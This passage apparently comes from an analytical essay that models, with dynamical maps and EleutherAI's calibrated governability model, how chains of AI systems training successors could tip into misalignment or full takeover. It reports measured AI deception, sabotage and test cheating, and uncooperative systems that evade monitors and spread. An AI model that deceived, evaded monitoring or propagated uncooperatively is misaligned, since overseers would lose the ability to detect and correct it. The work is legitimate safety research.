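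The slowness also gives people time to reverse the loss after the threshold is crossed. In the chain that stays at u = 0.02, the error takes about 115 generations to reach 0.76, the edge of the basin for u = 0.03. Until then, restoring u to 0.03 brings the error back to 0.44. After that, recovery requires u above 0.03. If human input falls to zero, the error reaches 0.76 in about 22 generations.

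The fixed points depend on the ratios between the illustrative values of u, b and k, while the speed depends on their absolute size. If all three were three times as large, the resting errors and the basin would be the same, but the passages of about 130 and 30 generations would take about 45 and 11. At EleutherAI's assumed pace of one major release every six months, the slower passage would shorten from about 65 years to about 22, and the faster one from about 15 years to about five and a half. Training methods are unlikely to stay the same for even the shortest of these periods. The map supports the claim that alignment is lost more slowly just past the threshold than far past it, but it can't be used to predict when.

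### How the capability gap can cross the threshold by itself

The aligned state can also vanish while people remove the same share of error as before, because a wider capability gap raises b. Keep u at 0.05 and k at 0.15, so that people and AI systems can together remove at most (0.20)²/0.60, or 0.067, in one generation. The resting error then depends on b as follows:

| New error b | Resting error at u = 0.05 |
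|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 0.065 | 0.56 |
| above 0.067 | none below 1 |

The chain also shows hysteresis. Once the error has reached 1, the chain recovers only if b falls below 0.05, the level of human input. Reducing b to 0.06 is not enough, even though that value was safe while b was rising.

In the straight-line map, new error changed the resting point but did not affect stability. In the curved map, a larger b raises the chain's error to a level at which AI systems correct less effectively, and the weaker correction raises the error further. Cleaner training can therefore prevent the loss of the aligned state as well as lower the resting error.

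A wider gap will probably reduce human input at the same time. Starting from u = 0.05 and b = 0.05, a fall in u to 0.04 alone would raise the resting error from 0.33 to 0.37, and a rise in b to 0.06 alone would raise it to 0.46. Both changes together would raise it to 0.60 and leave u barely above its threshold, which is 0.0397 when b = 0.06. A developer that tested each change separately would conclude that it had a comfortable margin.

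The gap may also weaken the AI overseers, which lowers k. At u = 0.03 and b = 0.05, a fall in k from 0.15 to 0.133 is enough to remove the aligned state. It would therefore be misleading to state the threshold as a single level of human input, because the critical level changes whenever training or AI oversight gets better or worse.

### When the loss is gradual

Even with AI-assisted correction, alignment is lost abruptly as human input falls only if k exceeds b. The two fixed points meet in a fold at an error of √(b/k). If k is smaller than b, this value is above 1, which is impossible for a share, and the resting error reaches 1 before a fold can occur.

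With k = 0.03 and b still at 0.05, the resting error is 0.43 at u = 0.10, 0.53 at 0.08 and 0.74 at 0.06, and it reaches 1 at u = 0.05. The error rises without a jump, and it begins to fall again as soon as u rises back above 0.05, so there is no hysteresis.

Gradual loss is easier to see coming, but this chain is worse off than the one with k = 0.15. At u = 0.10 its resting error is almost twice as large, and it loses the last of its alignment at a level of human input where the other chain still rests at 0.33. AI-assisted correction lowers the error and lets people withdraw further, but it also makes the eventual loss larger and harder to reverse:

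| AI-assisted correction k | Human input at which the aligned state is lost | Resting error just before the loss | Human input needed to recover from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.050 | 1.00 (no jump) | above 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.71 | above 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.58 | above 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | above 0.05 |

The last column never changes because AI systems contribute no correction when all of them are misaligned. A developer that relies more on AI-assisted correction can let human input fall lower before the aligned state vanishes, but must then raise it by more to recover alignment. When k is above 0.20, or in general above 4b, the aligned state survives even with no human input, although a chain that starts with enough misalignment still ends at 1.

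The table also shows a limit of this map. In every row, the resting error reaches at least 0.50 before the aligned state is lost. This holds generally, because a fold at some u above zero requires k to be less than 4b, which makes √(b/k) greater than one half. At least half of all AI work would be misaligned by then, so the state is aligned only in the sense that it is stable and better than the alternative. To keep the resting error below EleutherAI's high-risk line of 10%, the developer in the main example would need u above 0.365, about sixteen times the threshold. The map therefore cannot represent a chain that appears to have a low error until it fails, unless the measurements of that error are badly wrong.

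### Which assumption produces the threshold

The fold depends on the factor 1 − x in the last term. If AI systems corrected just as well when they were misaligned, the term would be kx and the map would be

x(next) = x + b − (u + k)x

This is a straight line with a resting error of b/(u + k). With the same numbers, the error rests at 0.20 when u = 0.10, at 0.25 when u = 0.05 and at 0.33 when u = 0, so human input can fall to zero without crossing a threshold. Removing AI-assisted correction also gives a straight line, with a resting error of b/u that climbs steadily to 1 as u falls to 0.05. Strong correction that weakens as the error grows makes abrupt loss possible.

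A published model in which only people correct confirms the contrast. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats alignment, τ, as a quantity that human effort restores and a widening gap erodes:

dτ/dt = (1 − τ)T − τηΔm

T is the human time spent on steering and checking AI systems, Δm is the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can verify, and η is the sensitivity of alignment to that gap. For any constant T and Δm, the aligned share, τ, has one stable value, T/(T + ηΔm). If ηΔm is 0.05, cutting T from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the misaligned share, 1 − τ, from 0.33 to 0.50, and another halving raises it to 0.67. With no human time, alignment decays exponentially. In this model, alignment can be lost completely, but the loss is gradual, and raising T again reverses it along the same path.

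The paper treats AI checkers as dangerous because AI systems that verify other AI systems share their blind spots, and the model represents this by multiplying η by a penalty much greater than 1. The penalty lowers the resting level of alignment, but there is still only one resting point because the penalty doesn't depend on how well aligned the checkers are. A penalty that rose steeply enough with the checkers' misalignment could produce a fold. The paper uses "stark bifurcation" to describe a choice between investing in oversight and neglecting it, but its alignment equation has no mathematical bifurcation as long as people contribute any time at all.

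Some automated correction probably does not depend on aligned AI. A formal proof checker, for example, works the same way whatever the values of the system that wrote the proof. Suppose that a quarter of the AI-assisted correction in the main example came from such tools, so that 0.0375 of the original 0.15 worked at every level of error. The aligned state would then just survive at u = 0, with a resting error of 0.67. If half of the correction were independent of alignment, the resting error at u = 0 would be 0.42. Relatively little independent correction would therefore remove the threshold, although keeping the error low would take considerably more. However, proof checkers cannot check values, and a language model used as a monitor may inherit the faults it is meant to find.

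Correction could also depend more strongly on aligned AI than the map assumes. Suppose that one AI system must find a fault, another must confirm it and a third must retrain the model, and that each is misaligned with independent probability x. The probability that all three are aligned is (1 − x)³, so the correction term becomes kx(1 − x)³. With b = 0.02 and k = 0.15, the original map has no threshold, and its resting error is only 0.16 even at u = 0. With the three-step process, the aligned state vanishes when u falls to 0.015, at an error of 0.30. With more steps, it could vanish at an even lower error. The result that a fold cannot happen until half of the work is misaligned holds only for the simplest form of dependence.

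Similar folds occur in models where the state that vanishes is a human ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) models two human abilities: reasoning about new problems and knowledge built up through learning. Reasoning helps people to acquire knowledge, and AI changes how strongly each ability sustains itself and the other. In one range of parameters, weakening the contribution of reasoning to knowledge removes the stable state through a fold. Jolakoski and colleagues call the model phenomenological, meaning that it describes possible behaviour without deriving it from known mechanisms, and stress that existing studies do not establish a lasting decline in ability among people who use AI. If such a decline did occur among the people who oversee AI systems, human input could fall abruptly, even at a company that had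 decided to keep it constant.

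## In what other ways can the aligned state be lost?

The fold arises because AI-assisted correction weakens as the error grows. A chain can also lose its aligned state in ways that don't require this dependence. Some are other kinds of bifurcation, in which the loss is gradual rather than abrupt. Others require no bifurcation, because the aligned state still exists and is stable, but the chain is no longer near it.

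### When copying errors outrun selection

Suppose a developer has many models and chooses which of them to build on for the next generation. It never repairs an unsound model and only favours sound ones. Let y be the share of sound models, so that the error x is 1 − y. A sound model leaves σ times as many successors as an unsound one, and a share Q of its successors are sound too. Unsound models have only unsound successors. Then

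y(next) = σQy / (σy + 1 − y)

The numerator counts the sound successors and the denominator counts all successors. With σ = 2 and Q = 0.9, a sound share of 0.50 grows to 0.60 after one generation and 0.675 after two, and eventually settles at 0.80.

Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, analysed this kind of competition among molecules that copy themselves with occasional mistakes. In the simpler notation of *Chance and Necessity in Evolution*, a later treatment of RNA, the long-run share of the faithful type is

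y\* = (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1)

With σ = 2 this is 2Q − 1, which gives 0.8 at Q = 0.9, 0.4 at Q = 0.7 and zero at Q = 0.5. The faithful type persists only if Qσ exceeds 1, the *error threshold*. Below that value, the faithful type makes faithful copies more slowly than its mutants multiply.

A share of zero is also a fixed point, because selection cannot increase the share of sound models when there are none. The multiplier is σQ at zero and 1/(σQ) at y\*. As σQ falls through 1, the two points meet at zero and exchange stability, which makes this a *transcritical bifurcation*.

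In a chain of AI systems, human oversight would affect σ. If reviewers can no longer tell sound models from unsound ones, they will choose both equally often, and σ will fall to 1. If Q stays at 0.9, the sound share is 0.80 at σ = 2, 0.70 at 1.5, 0.50 at 1.25 and 0.40 at 1.2, and it reaches zero at 1.11. The share falls continuously, but half of the original share is lost between σ = 1.2 and σ = 1.11, which is about a tenth of the decline in σ from 2 to 1.11.

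Eigen also derived a limit on how much information copying can preserve. If a molecule has v units and each copies correctly with probability q, the whole copies correctly with probability Q = q^v. The longest sequence that selection can maintain is then about

v = ln σ/(1 − q)

With σ = 2, the limit is 693 units at q = 0.999 and 69 at q = 0.99. Stronger selection helps little because the limit grows only with the logarithm of σ. At q = 0.999, raising σ from 2 to 10 extends the limit to about 2,300 units. *Chance and Necessity in Evolution* reports that RNA viruses copy themselves with an accuracy near the critical value.

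If an AI system's values consisted of 100 commitments, and each passed independently to the next generation with probability 0.99, only 37% of successors would inherit them all. For the aligned state to persist, sound models would have to produce at least 2.7 times as many successors as unsound ones. A detailed set of values would be harder to preserve than a short one, unless the commitments support each other and training transmits them together.

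This calculation treats a model that has lost one commitment as no better than a model that has lost all of them. Biologists call the corresponding assumption a single-peak fitness landscape, and it can determine whether the loss is abrupt. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) computes the case where the master sequence copies ten times as fast as every other. The transition is sharper for longer sequences, and beyond it the population "loses memory" of the master. *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013) finds no sharp transition when each mutation lowers fitness by a fixed step. A developer that could recognise and mildly penalise each small loss would therefore be safer than one that notices only whether a model passes or fails.

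Many mutations change a molecule's sequence without changing its shape. *Chance and Necessity in Evolution* shows that if a share λ of mutations are harmless in this way, the effective fidelity rises to Q + λ(1 − Q). With σ = 2 and λ = 0.2, the shape survives until Q falls to 0.375. If λ is above 1/σ, the shape survives at any mutation rate. AI training constantly changes a model's weights, but many different sets of weights may produce the same values, and a chain needs to preserve only the values. How often changes to the weights leave the values intact is an empirical question.

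Repair removes the threshold. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, back mutation, the counterpart of repair, can maintain the fittest type even past the error threshold. If people make 5% of unsound models sound in each generation and Q = 0.9, a third of the models are sound in the long run, even if selection has stopped. Without repair, raising σQ above 1 restores the sound share only if a sound model remains or the developer has kept a copy of one.

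The gradual decline is the basic case, but it has exceptions. *Error threshold in simple landscapes* reports a continuous transition for a single favoured sequence, although an earlier argument from physics had predicted a jump. But in *A Population Genetic Approach to the Quasispecies Model*, which describes the population only by how common each kind of unit is, the favoured state vanishes abruptly when the error rate per unit reaches about 0.24.

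### When a majority vote stops carrying information

A developer might try to stop errors from accumulating by having several AI systems vote. Von Neumann (1952) calculated how far voting can protect a long chain of unreliable parts in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His basic device outputs the majority value of its three inputs, but with probability e it gives the opposite answer.

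In a chain of AI systems, three copies of the current generation could each judge whether some behaviour is acceptable, and the next generation could learn the majority verdict. Let p be the probability that one copy is wrong. If the copies err independently, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. Training then reverses the verdict with probability e, so

p(next) = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

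| Reversal rate e | Resting error | Multiplier at the resting error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| 1/6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At an error of 0.50, a yes-or-no verdict is no better than a coin toss. For any e from 1/6 up to one half, the chain approaches this error wherever it starts. Von Neumann wrote that the process then degenerates to "total irrelevance".

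The map is symmetric between right and wrong answers, so below e = 1/6 it has two stable fixed points. At e = 0.10, one is an error of 0.146, where the chain mostly transmits the intended verdict, and the other is 0.854, where it mostly transmits the opposite. An unstable fixed point lies between them at 0.50. At e = 1/6, all three merge into one stable point in a *pitchfork bifurcation*. The resting error rises continuously but very steeply as e approaches 1/6, from 0.38 to 0.50 while e increases by less than 0.007.

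Reducing e makes the vote work again, but it may not restore the original verdict, because voting amplifies whichever answer is slightly ahead. In the equation, the right answer always keeps some of its lead. At e = 0.20, a chain that starts at an error of 0.31 is still at about 0.445 after ten generations, and lowering e at that point would restore the right answer. With a small number of real models, chance could by then have put the wrong answer ahead, and better training would entrench it.

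AI copies are especially likely to violate the assumption of independent errors. Suppose that on a share c of questions the three copies answer as one, because they inherited the same fault. A repetition of von Neumann's calculation puts the threshold at

e = 1/2 − 1/(3 − c)

If c is one half, the threshold falls from 0.167 to 0.10. At that noise level, independent copies would have settled at an error rate of 0.146. If c is 1, the threshold falls to zero and voting has no benefit. More voters help only to the extent that they add independent judgement. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends von Neumann's bound to larger majorities, and with five independent voters the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.233.

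Von Neumann found a much stricter limit for machines that also compute. A computing step combines different pieces of information, so its inputs need not agree and voting cannot protect it. In the worst case, the errors of its three inputs add up. If such a step follows every vote, his proof guarantees a bounded error only when e is below 0.0073. The bound is 6% at that limit, and the proof gives no bound just above it. Two solutions of his equation merge at the limit, as in a fold. Judgements about values might resemble this case if each new verdict builds on several earlier ones.

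He adds that the figure of 0.0073 "has no absolute significance", because repeated voting at each step would relax it, but that 1/6 is a real limit for this device. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) proves that formulas built from two-input gates also have a noise threshold, so such limits are not unique to his design. Each additional layer in his construction also roughly triples the number of parts.

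### When correction is too strong

In all the losses so far, correction is too weak and the multiplier rises to +1. A multiplier can also fall to −1, and then the chain overshoots. This requires an error that can have either sign. For example, a model might be too willing to help with dangerous requests or too quick to refuse harmless ones.

If developers correct an error x with strength c, the next generation has an error of (1 − c)x. With c = 0.5, half of the error remains. With c = 1.5, an error of 0.20 becomes −0.10 and then 0.05, so it still shrinks towards zero. With c = 2, the error alternates forever between x and −x. With c = 2.2, an error of 0.10 becomes −0.12, then 0.144, then −0.173, so it grows with each generation. The change at c = 2, where the multiplier 1 − c passes −1, is called a *flip bifurcation*.

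Falling human input moves the multiplier towards +1, away from this danger. In the map with AI-assisted correction, a flip would require u + k to exceed 2, meaning that people and AI systems were removing more error than existed. *A Population Genetic Approach to the Quasispecies Model* describes a related oscillation with a different cause. When the error rate per unit is above 0.86, nearly every unit mutates at each copying, and the population alternates between a sequence and its complement.

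Delay makes overshooting easier. If developers correct each generation for the error they measured in the one before it, the oscillation no longer dies out once c reaches 1. At c = 1, when they try to remove the whole error, the errors are 0.10, 0.10, 0, −0.10, −0.10 and 0, and this cycle repeats indefinitely. In either case, the remedy is to correct more gently or use more recent measurements.

### When a shock crosses the edge of the basin

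*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes tipping caused by a bifurcation from two other kinds. In *noise-induced tipping*, random disturbances push a system away from a state that is still stable. In *rate-induced tipping*, the stable state moves too fast for the system to follow.

A simple model of the Earth's temperature illustrates noise-induced tipping. The model has a stable warm state and an unstable one at a lower temperature. If the temperature drops below the unstable state, ice reflects more sunlight and the planet cools until ice covers it. In a simulation of the model, noise alone is enough to cause this while every parameter stays fixed.

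The map with AI-assisted correction has the same structure inverted, with the edge of the basin above the resting error. With b = 0.05 and k = 0.15, a fall in human input brings the resting error and the edge closer together. It also slows recovery, so small random errors accumulate. If each generation adds a random error with a typical size of 0.02, the chain's usual distance from its resting point is about 0.02/√(1 − m²), where m is the multiplier.

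| Human input u | Distance from resting error to edge | Usual distance from resting error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 0.025 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

At u = 0.05, the edge is about fifteen times as far from the resting error as the chain usually strays. At u = 0.025, which is still above the fold, it is less than twice as far. The true margin is narrower because the pull back towards the resting error weakens near the edge. A single accident that raised the error by 0.20, perhaps from an unnoticed contaminated data set or faulty grader, would be harmless at u = 0.03 but would tip the chain at u = 0.025.

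A large shock is less likely to occur in a short chain than in a long one. If each generation carries a 1% risk of a large enough shock, the total risk is about 10% over ten generations and 63% over a hundred. The climate study that Ashwin and colleagues build on found a typical wait of 100,000 years between transitions, which is long enough for small fluctuations to combine. AI development is unlikely to go through a comparable number of generations, so noise-induced loss of alignment depends mostly on rare, large accidents. Once the chain has crossed the edge, recovery is subject to the same hysteresis as after a fold.

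### When conditions change too fast

*Rate-induced Tipping in Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Kiers, 2019) compares rate-induced tipping to pulling a tablecloth from under dishes. The dishes move with the cloth if it is pulled slowly, but a quick pull over the same distance leaves them behind.

Ashwin and colleagues work out a case that can be solved exactly:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, dλ/dt = r

Here μ is a positive constant and λ is a condition that changes at the rate r. If λ stops at any value, the system has a stable state at x = −λ − √μ, and the edge of its basin is always 2√μ away. Nothing about that state's stability depends on λ. But while λ is changing the stable state keeps moving, and x lags behind it. Writing y for x + λ gives

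dy/dt = y² − (μ − r)

which has a stable solution only when r is below μ. With μ = 1, the system follows half a unit behind at r = 0.75, and no starting point allows it to keep up once r exceeds 1. Mathematically this is a fold in which speed is the parameter. Ashwin and colleagues warn against confusing it with ordinary bifurcation tipping, because the stable state never disappears, only the ability to track it. In their climate model, the parameters move between the same two safe settings in both of two runs. The temperature recovers when the rate constant is 0.18 per year and runs away when it is 0.19.

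Withdrawing human input faster does not cause rate-induced tipping in the map with AI-assisted correction, because the chain's error lags below the rising resting error and so stays away from the edge. Such tipping requires a lag in the dangerous direction, and overseers' understanding of AI systems could lag that way.

Let z be the distance between what the systems can do and what their overseers understand. Each generation adds an advance g. The overseers then catch up by az(1 − z): a wider gap leaves more to learn, but they learn with the help of AI systems whose explanations they can check less and less well as the gap widens. So

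z(next) = z + g − az(1 − z)

The gap z is scaled so that overseers stop gaining ground at z = 1. The danger comes from how fast capability rises. If it stops rising at any level, however high, its advance per generation, g, is zero and every gap below 1 closes. The gap can settle at a constant size only if g is at most a/4, which is 0.10 per generation for an illustrative a of 0.4. This model is the earlier map without human input, with g replacing new error.

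That limit applies to an advance that goes on indefinitely. In a short chain, the outcome depends on how the developers divide up the total. Suppose capability rises by 1.2 units and then stops:

| Generations used | Advance per generation | Largest gap while capability rises | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.08 | below 0.28 | closes |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.93 | closes slowly |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.02 | widens |
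| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | widens |

All four developers end with equally capable systems. The developer that takes four generations exceeds the steady limit threefold but still recovers because it stops in time. The developer that takes three generations loses control of the gap.

### Why it is hard to rule out tipping by speed

To rule out a fold, a developer would have to show that a stable aligned state exists under all the conditions it expects to meet. This would not rule out rate-induced tipping, which happens even though such a state exists throughout. For that, the developer would also need to know how fast the state moves, how fast the chain recovers and how far away the edge is. In the simplest case, the chain lags δ/(1 − m) behind a resting point that moves by δ per generation, where m is the multiplier. This lag must stay smaller than the distance to the edge. If m is 0.9 and the edge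 is 0.20 away, δ must be below 0.02.

Measuring m takes several generations trained under the same conditions, but AI developers change the data, the training method and often the architecture each time. One generation's recovery rate may therefore be a poor predictor of the next generation's. The distance to the edge is harder to measure safely, because a chain that stays near its resting point provides no evidence about it. In the example above, four successful releases would look reassuring, although the last came within 0.07 of the edge.

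Redesign also turns gradual change into steps. Kiers shows that the faster conditions shift, the closer the shift comes to a single jump, and that the system then tips if its old resting state lies outside the basin of the new one. A system that moves in steps can tip even when every earlier resting state lies within the later basins. Kiers also found cases in which only the stepwise or only the continuous version of a process tips, so a continuous model of a stepwise process can give the wrong answer.

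There also isn't always a single critical rate of change to stay below. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fractals in rate-induced tipping*, show that the boundary between tipping and not tipping can be an infinitely intricate fractal, so that safe and unsafe rates lie close together. One of their examples is a one-dimensional map made of straight pieces. A very wide basin of attraction doesn't fully protect a system either. Ashwin and colleagues describe a system with one resting state that attracts every starting point, yet a fast enough change still throws the system far from that state.

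These results show what is possible but are not evidence that AI values behave this way. People also have more control over AI development than over the climate. They can test a new model before building on it, discard it, or wait until their understanding has caught up, and each of these slows the effective rate of change. Ashwin and colleagues note that fast enough change can even suppress a bifurcation tipping that slow change would cause. But a developer that relies on going slowly needs to estimate how slow is slow enough, and it cannot do that from the records of a few dissimilar generations. The usual warning signs may also be missing, because neither noise-induced nor rate-induced tipping requires a change of stability.

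### The routes compared

| Route | What changes | Abrupt or gradual | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | Correction can no longer match new error at any moderate level of error | Abrupt, though slow just past the threshold | Only with more human input than before the loss |
| Transcritical | Sound models no longer leave enough sound successors (Qσ falls below 1) | Gradual in the basic model | Yes, if a sound model or a copy of one remains |
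| Pitchfork | Training reverses too many majority verdicts (e reaches 1/6 with three independent voters) | Gradual, but steep near the end | Voting works again, but may settle on the wrong verdict |
| Flip | Correction overshoots by more than the original error | Swings that grow with each generation | Yes, with gentler correction |
| Noise-induced | An accident pushes the chain over the edge of the basin | Abrupt | Only if people bring the error back inside the basin |
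| Rate-induced | Conditions change faster than the chain can follow | Abrupt once the chain crosses the edge | Slowing down is enough only before the crossing |

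## Does a shrinking human share of AI development create a tipping point?

The maps in the previous sections used illustrative numbers, but EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*, written mainly by David Johnston, estimates its parameters from public data. It models a human workforce of fixed size whose share of AI development shrinks as AI labour grows. In the model, this lets uncooperative work build up, but almost always gradually. An abrupt loss normally requires some other change, such as more accidental misbehaviour or uncooperative systems that spread slightly better.

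### Two pools of AI labour and a fixed pool of people

EleutherAI measures everything relative to the AI labour that exists at the time. Let x be the uncooperative share of AI labour, y = 1 − x the cooperative share, and h the ratio of human to AI labour. The number of people stays constant, so h halves each time AI labour doubles. The ratio starts at 5, because EleutherAI estimates that AI currently speeds up human developers by about 20%.

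New uncooperative labour has two sources. People and cooperative AI systems produce some by accident, and this leakage is a share ℓ of what they make. Uncooperative systems also produce more of their own kind, at a rate p compared with the rate at which cooperative systems reproduce. Before any correction, the flow of new uncooperative labour is

G = ℓ(y + h) + px

Developers have working fixes for a fraction O of this misbehaviour. Some fixes destroy the labour they catch, as when a filter blocks an answer. Others redirect it, as when retraining produces an equally capable model without the fault. If the destroyed fraction is δ, total new labour is

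F = y + h + px − δOG

and the uncooperative share moves towards its share of new labour:

x′ = γ((1 − O)G/F − x)

The prime stands for change per unit of growth in AI labour, not per year, and one unit is growth by a factor of about 2.7. The turnover rate γ determines how quickly new systems replace old ones. Because change is measured against growth rather than time, faster AI progress makes the same path unfold sooner but doesn't alter its shape.

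At today's central values (x = 0.05, h = 5 and ℓ = 0.062), leakage is 0.062 × 5.95, or 0.37, and uncooperative systems add 0.05. Fixes catch 28% of the sum, leaving 0.30 out of 5.92 units of new labour. New labour is therefore about 5% uncooperative, the same as the existing pool. If people contributed nothing and all the rates stayed the same, 8% of new labour would be uncooperative, and the pool's uncooperative share would rise. Human labour leaks as much per unit as cooperative AI labour, but it includes no uncooperative pool that copies itself.

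The fraction O depends on three stocks: misbehaviour that developers have documented but not fixed (D), misbehaviour they have fixed (S), and everything that makes misbehaviour hard to observe (E). They change as follows:

D′ = m(y + h)/F − ρD − D

S′ = ρD − S

E′ = c + amx/F − E

People and cooperative AI systems document problems at a rate set by m, and developers fix them at the rate ρ. The constant c represents passive opacity, the difficulty that comes with larger and stranger systems even if none of them hides anything. Uncooperative systems also evade monitoring deliberately, and the parameter a measures how much better they are at evading than cooperative systems are at monitoring. The last term in each line represents dilution, because an existing stock of monitors covers a smaller part of a larger AI workforce. Observers see the fraction (D + S)/(D + S + E) of misbehaviour, but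 only the part developers have fixed counts towards correction, so O = S/(D + S + E).

In the transmission map, people supply human input by monitoring and by diluting inherited error. Both contributions shrink with h. Monitoring by cooperative AI systems is AI-assisted correction, which shrinks with y.

### How much the data pin down

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed uncooperative share | 2.5% | OpenAI's monitors found deception rates from 4.8% down to 1.6% in successive models; Google DeepMind's audits found sabotage in 2–3% of simulated tasks |
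| Observed fraction of misbehaviour | 50% | Experimental monitors caught 30–90%; organisations detect about 43% of their own security breaches |
| True uncooperative share | 5% | The first figure divided by the second |
| Leakage ℓ | 0.062 | Chosen so that today's share is roughly steady; assumed equal for people and AI |
| Self-propagation p | 1 | No measurement; a starting assumption of equality |
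| Evasion advantage a | 2 | A judgement that evaders have more at stake and try harder |
| Fix rate ρ | 1.27 | Known misbehaviour in five Anthropic model reports halved about every four months, while AI labour doubles in about five |
| Destroyed fraction δ | 0.7 | A rule of thumb about how much correction is filtering |

Errors in almost every other row affect the estimate of leakage. If monitors detect 30% of misbehaviour rather than 50%, the true share today is above 8%, and leakage must be higher to account for it. EleutherAI also has no strong reason to prefer an evasion advantage of 2 over one of 10.

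The observed 2.5% is an average of figures from different settings. Most of OpenAI's traffic has nothing to do with AI development, and the sabotage rate that Google DeepMind found fell to fractions of a percent when the scenarios became more natural. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides a newer figure from a more relevant setting. AI systems tried to repair alignment faults in other models, and a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) for cheating. The similarity to 2.5% is only partly reassuring, because a flag does not confirm cheating and none of the confirmed attempts became a reported method.

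A more serious weakness is that the calibration counts all misbehaviour as self-propagating, though very little of it is today. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language guide to the model, acknowledges that uncooperative models cannot currently sustain themselves without human help. EleutherAI expects this to change, and the calibration treats present misbehaviour as if it already had. If only a tenth of misbehaviour is self-propagating, the uncooperative pool settles at about 1.5% of AI labour, far below the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk.

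### The central run

With the central values, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and settles at about 25%. AI labour overtakes human labour after 2.3 doublings, which is about a year at one doubling every five months. The curve for the uncooperative share has no kink or peak at that point, and the processes that decide the outcome begin earlier and continue long afterwards.

The share reaches 10% only when AI labour is about ten times human labour, roughly 1.4 years after parity. It passes 20% more than five years after parity. EleutherAI concludes that developers should not plan for a single handover that they must reach in good condition, because the share can still worsen for years after people become a small part of the workforce.

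With most plausible parameter values, failure either happens faster or doesn't happen. EleutherAI drew seven of the parameters at random from wide ranges, and about 35% of the runs stayed below 10%. Among the runs that ended above 20%, the median run crossed that level when AI labour was ten times human labour, and the fastest quarter crossed it within about five months of AI labour matching human labour. When leakage and self-propagation also fluctuated over time, the share of runs that stayed below 10% fell to between 20% and 29%, depending on how strong the fluctuations were. It fell because favourable periods add little safety to offset the lasting harm that unfavourable periods can do.

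Changing human inputs alone does not improve the long-run outcome in the central run. A developer can start with fewer uncooperative systems, reduce the leakage from human labour, or make people better at monitoring, and the share still converges to the same level. This is because the model assumes a fixed human workforce, so as AI labour grows, the terms that depend on h shrink towards zero, however favourable they were at the start.

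### What would keep the share below 10%

Changes that affect AI labour itself do alter the long-run state. Each of the following is enough alone to bring the central run below 10%:

- about three times as much monitoring relative to total investment in AI development;
- a fix rate about six times as high;
- leakage from AI labour at about half the estimated level;
- uncooperative systems that propagate about 30% less effectively than cooperative ones.

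Developers can achieve the first two by investing in them. EleutherAI treats the others mainly as ways the world might turn out to be easier than it estimated. Fixing also has sharply diminishing returns. Even an extremely high fix rate leaves about 8% of labour uncooperative, because developers can only fix what they have observed.

EleutherAI uses the factor of three to suggest that safety investment should roughly triple. This assumes that tripling spending triples monitoring. If returns diminish, so that monitoring grows with the square root of spending, tripling monitoring would require nine times the spending.

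### Where the stable states lie

The simulations show where the central run ends, but not whether a threshold lies nearby. The following calculation uses only the published equations, but it is not EleutherAI's. It removes people (h = 0), gives both pools equal self-propagation (p = 1), and sets the monitoring constant m and the opacity constant c to 1, very close to their central values.

At a fixed point, the uncooperative share of new labour must equal x. After simplification, this gives

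ℓy = OG[(1 − δ) + δy]

where G = 1 − (1 − ℓ)y. The left side is the cooperative labour that leaks away. On the right, OG is the uncooperative labour that fixes catch. The part 1 − δ becomes cooperative labour directly. The destroyed part δ raises the cooperative share only indirectly, by shrinking the total, and this helps in proportion to the cooperative labour that remains.

The three monitoring stocks must also be steady, which gives

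O = 0.56y/(y + F + 2x)

The factor 0.56 is ρ/(1 + ρ), the fraction of documented problems that developers have fixed, and the 2 is the evasion advantage.

At y = 0.75, O is 0.19 and G is 0.297, and both sides of the first equation come to about 0.046. At y = 0.065, both come to 0.0040. At y = 0, both are zero. The central values therefore give a stable uncooperative share of 0.25, which agrees with the simulations, an unstable one of about 0.935, and another stable one at 1. Changing leakage moves them:

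| Leakage ℓ | Resting uncooperative share | Edge of its basin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.095 | none below 1 |
| 0.050 | 0.18 | none below 1 |
| 0.062 | 0.25 | 0.935 |
| 0.070 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| 0.080 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| above 0.0804 | none below 1 | – |

The two lower fixed points meet in a fold at a leakage of about 0.080, only 30% above the central estimate. A return from full takeover requires leakage below 0.056, so the central estimate lies in the range where hysteresis occurs. The fold would move down to the central estimate if the time to halve a known kind of misbehaviour rose from four months to about six and a half.

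The margin for self-propagation is much smaller. With leakage at 0.062, the fold occurs when p is about 1.038. Johnston's companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, gives the same result from the full model, where a 3–4% increase in p tips the system into full takeover. No existing measurement could distinguish a p of 1.00 from one of 1.04.

Selection alone could also raise p. EleutherAI points out that some behaviours in an uncooperative pool will spread better than others and so make up more of each new generation. Suppose half of the pool propagates at 0.9 and the other half at 1.1. The average starts at 1 and, if nothing else changes the mixture, rises to 1.01 after one generation, 1.02 after two and 1.038 after four, which is about where the fold occurs. Cooperative behaviours would also vary, and selection among them could restore the balance. The published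 model leaves out both effects because it holds p constant.

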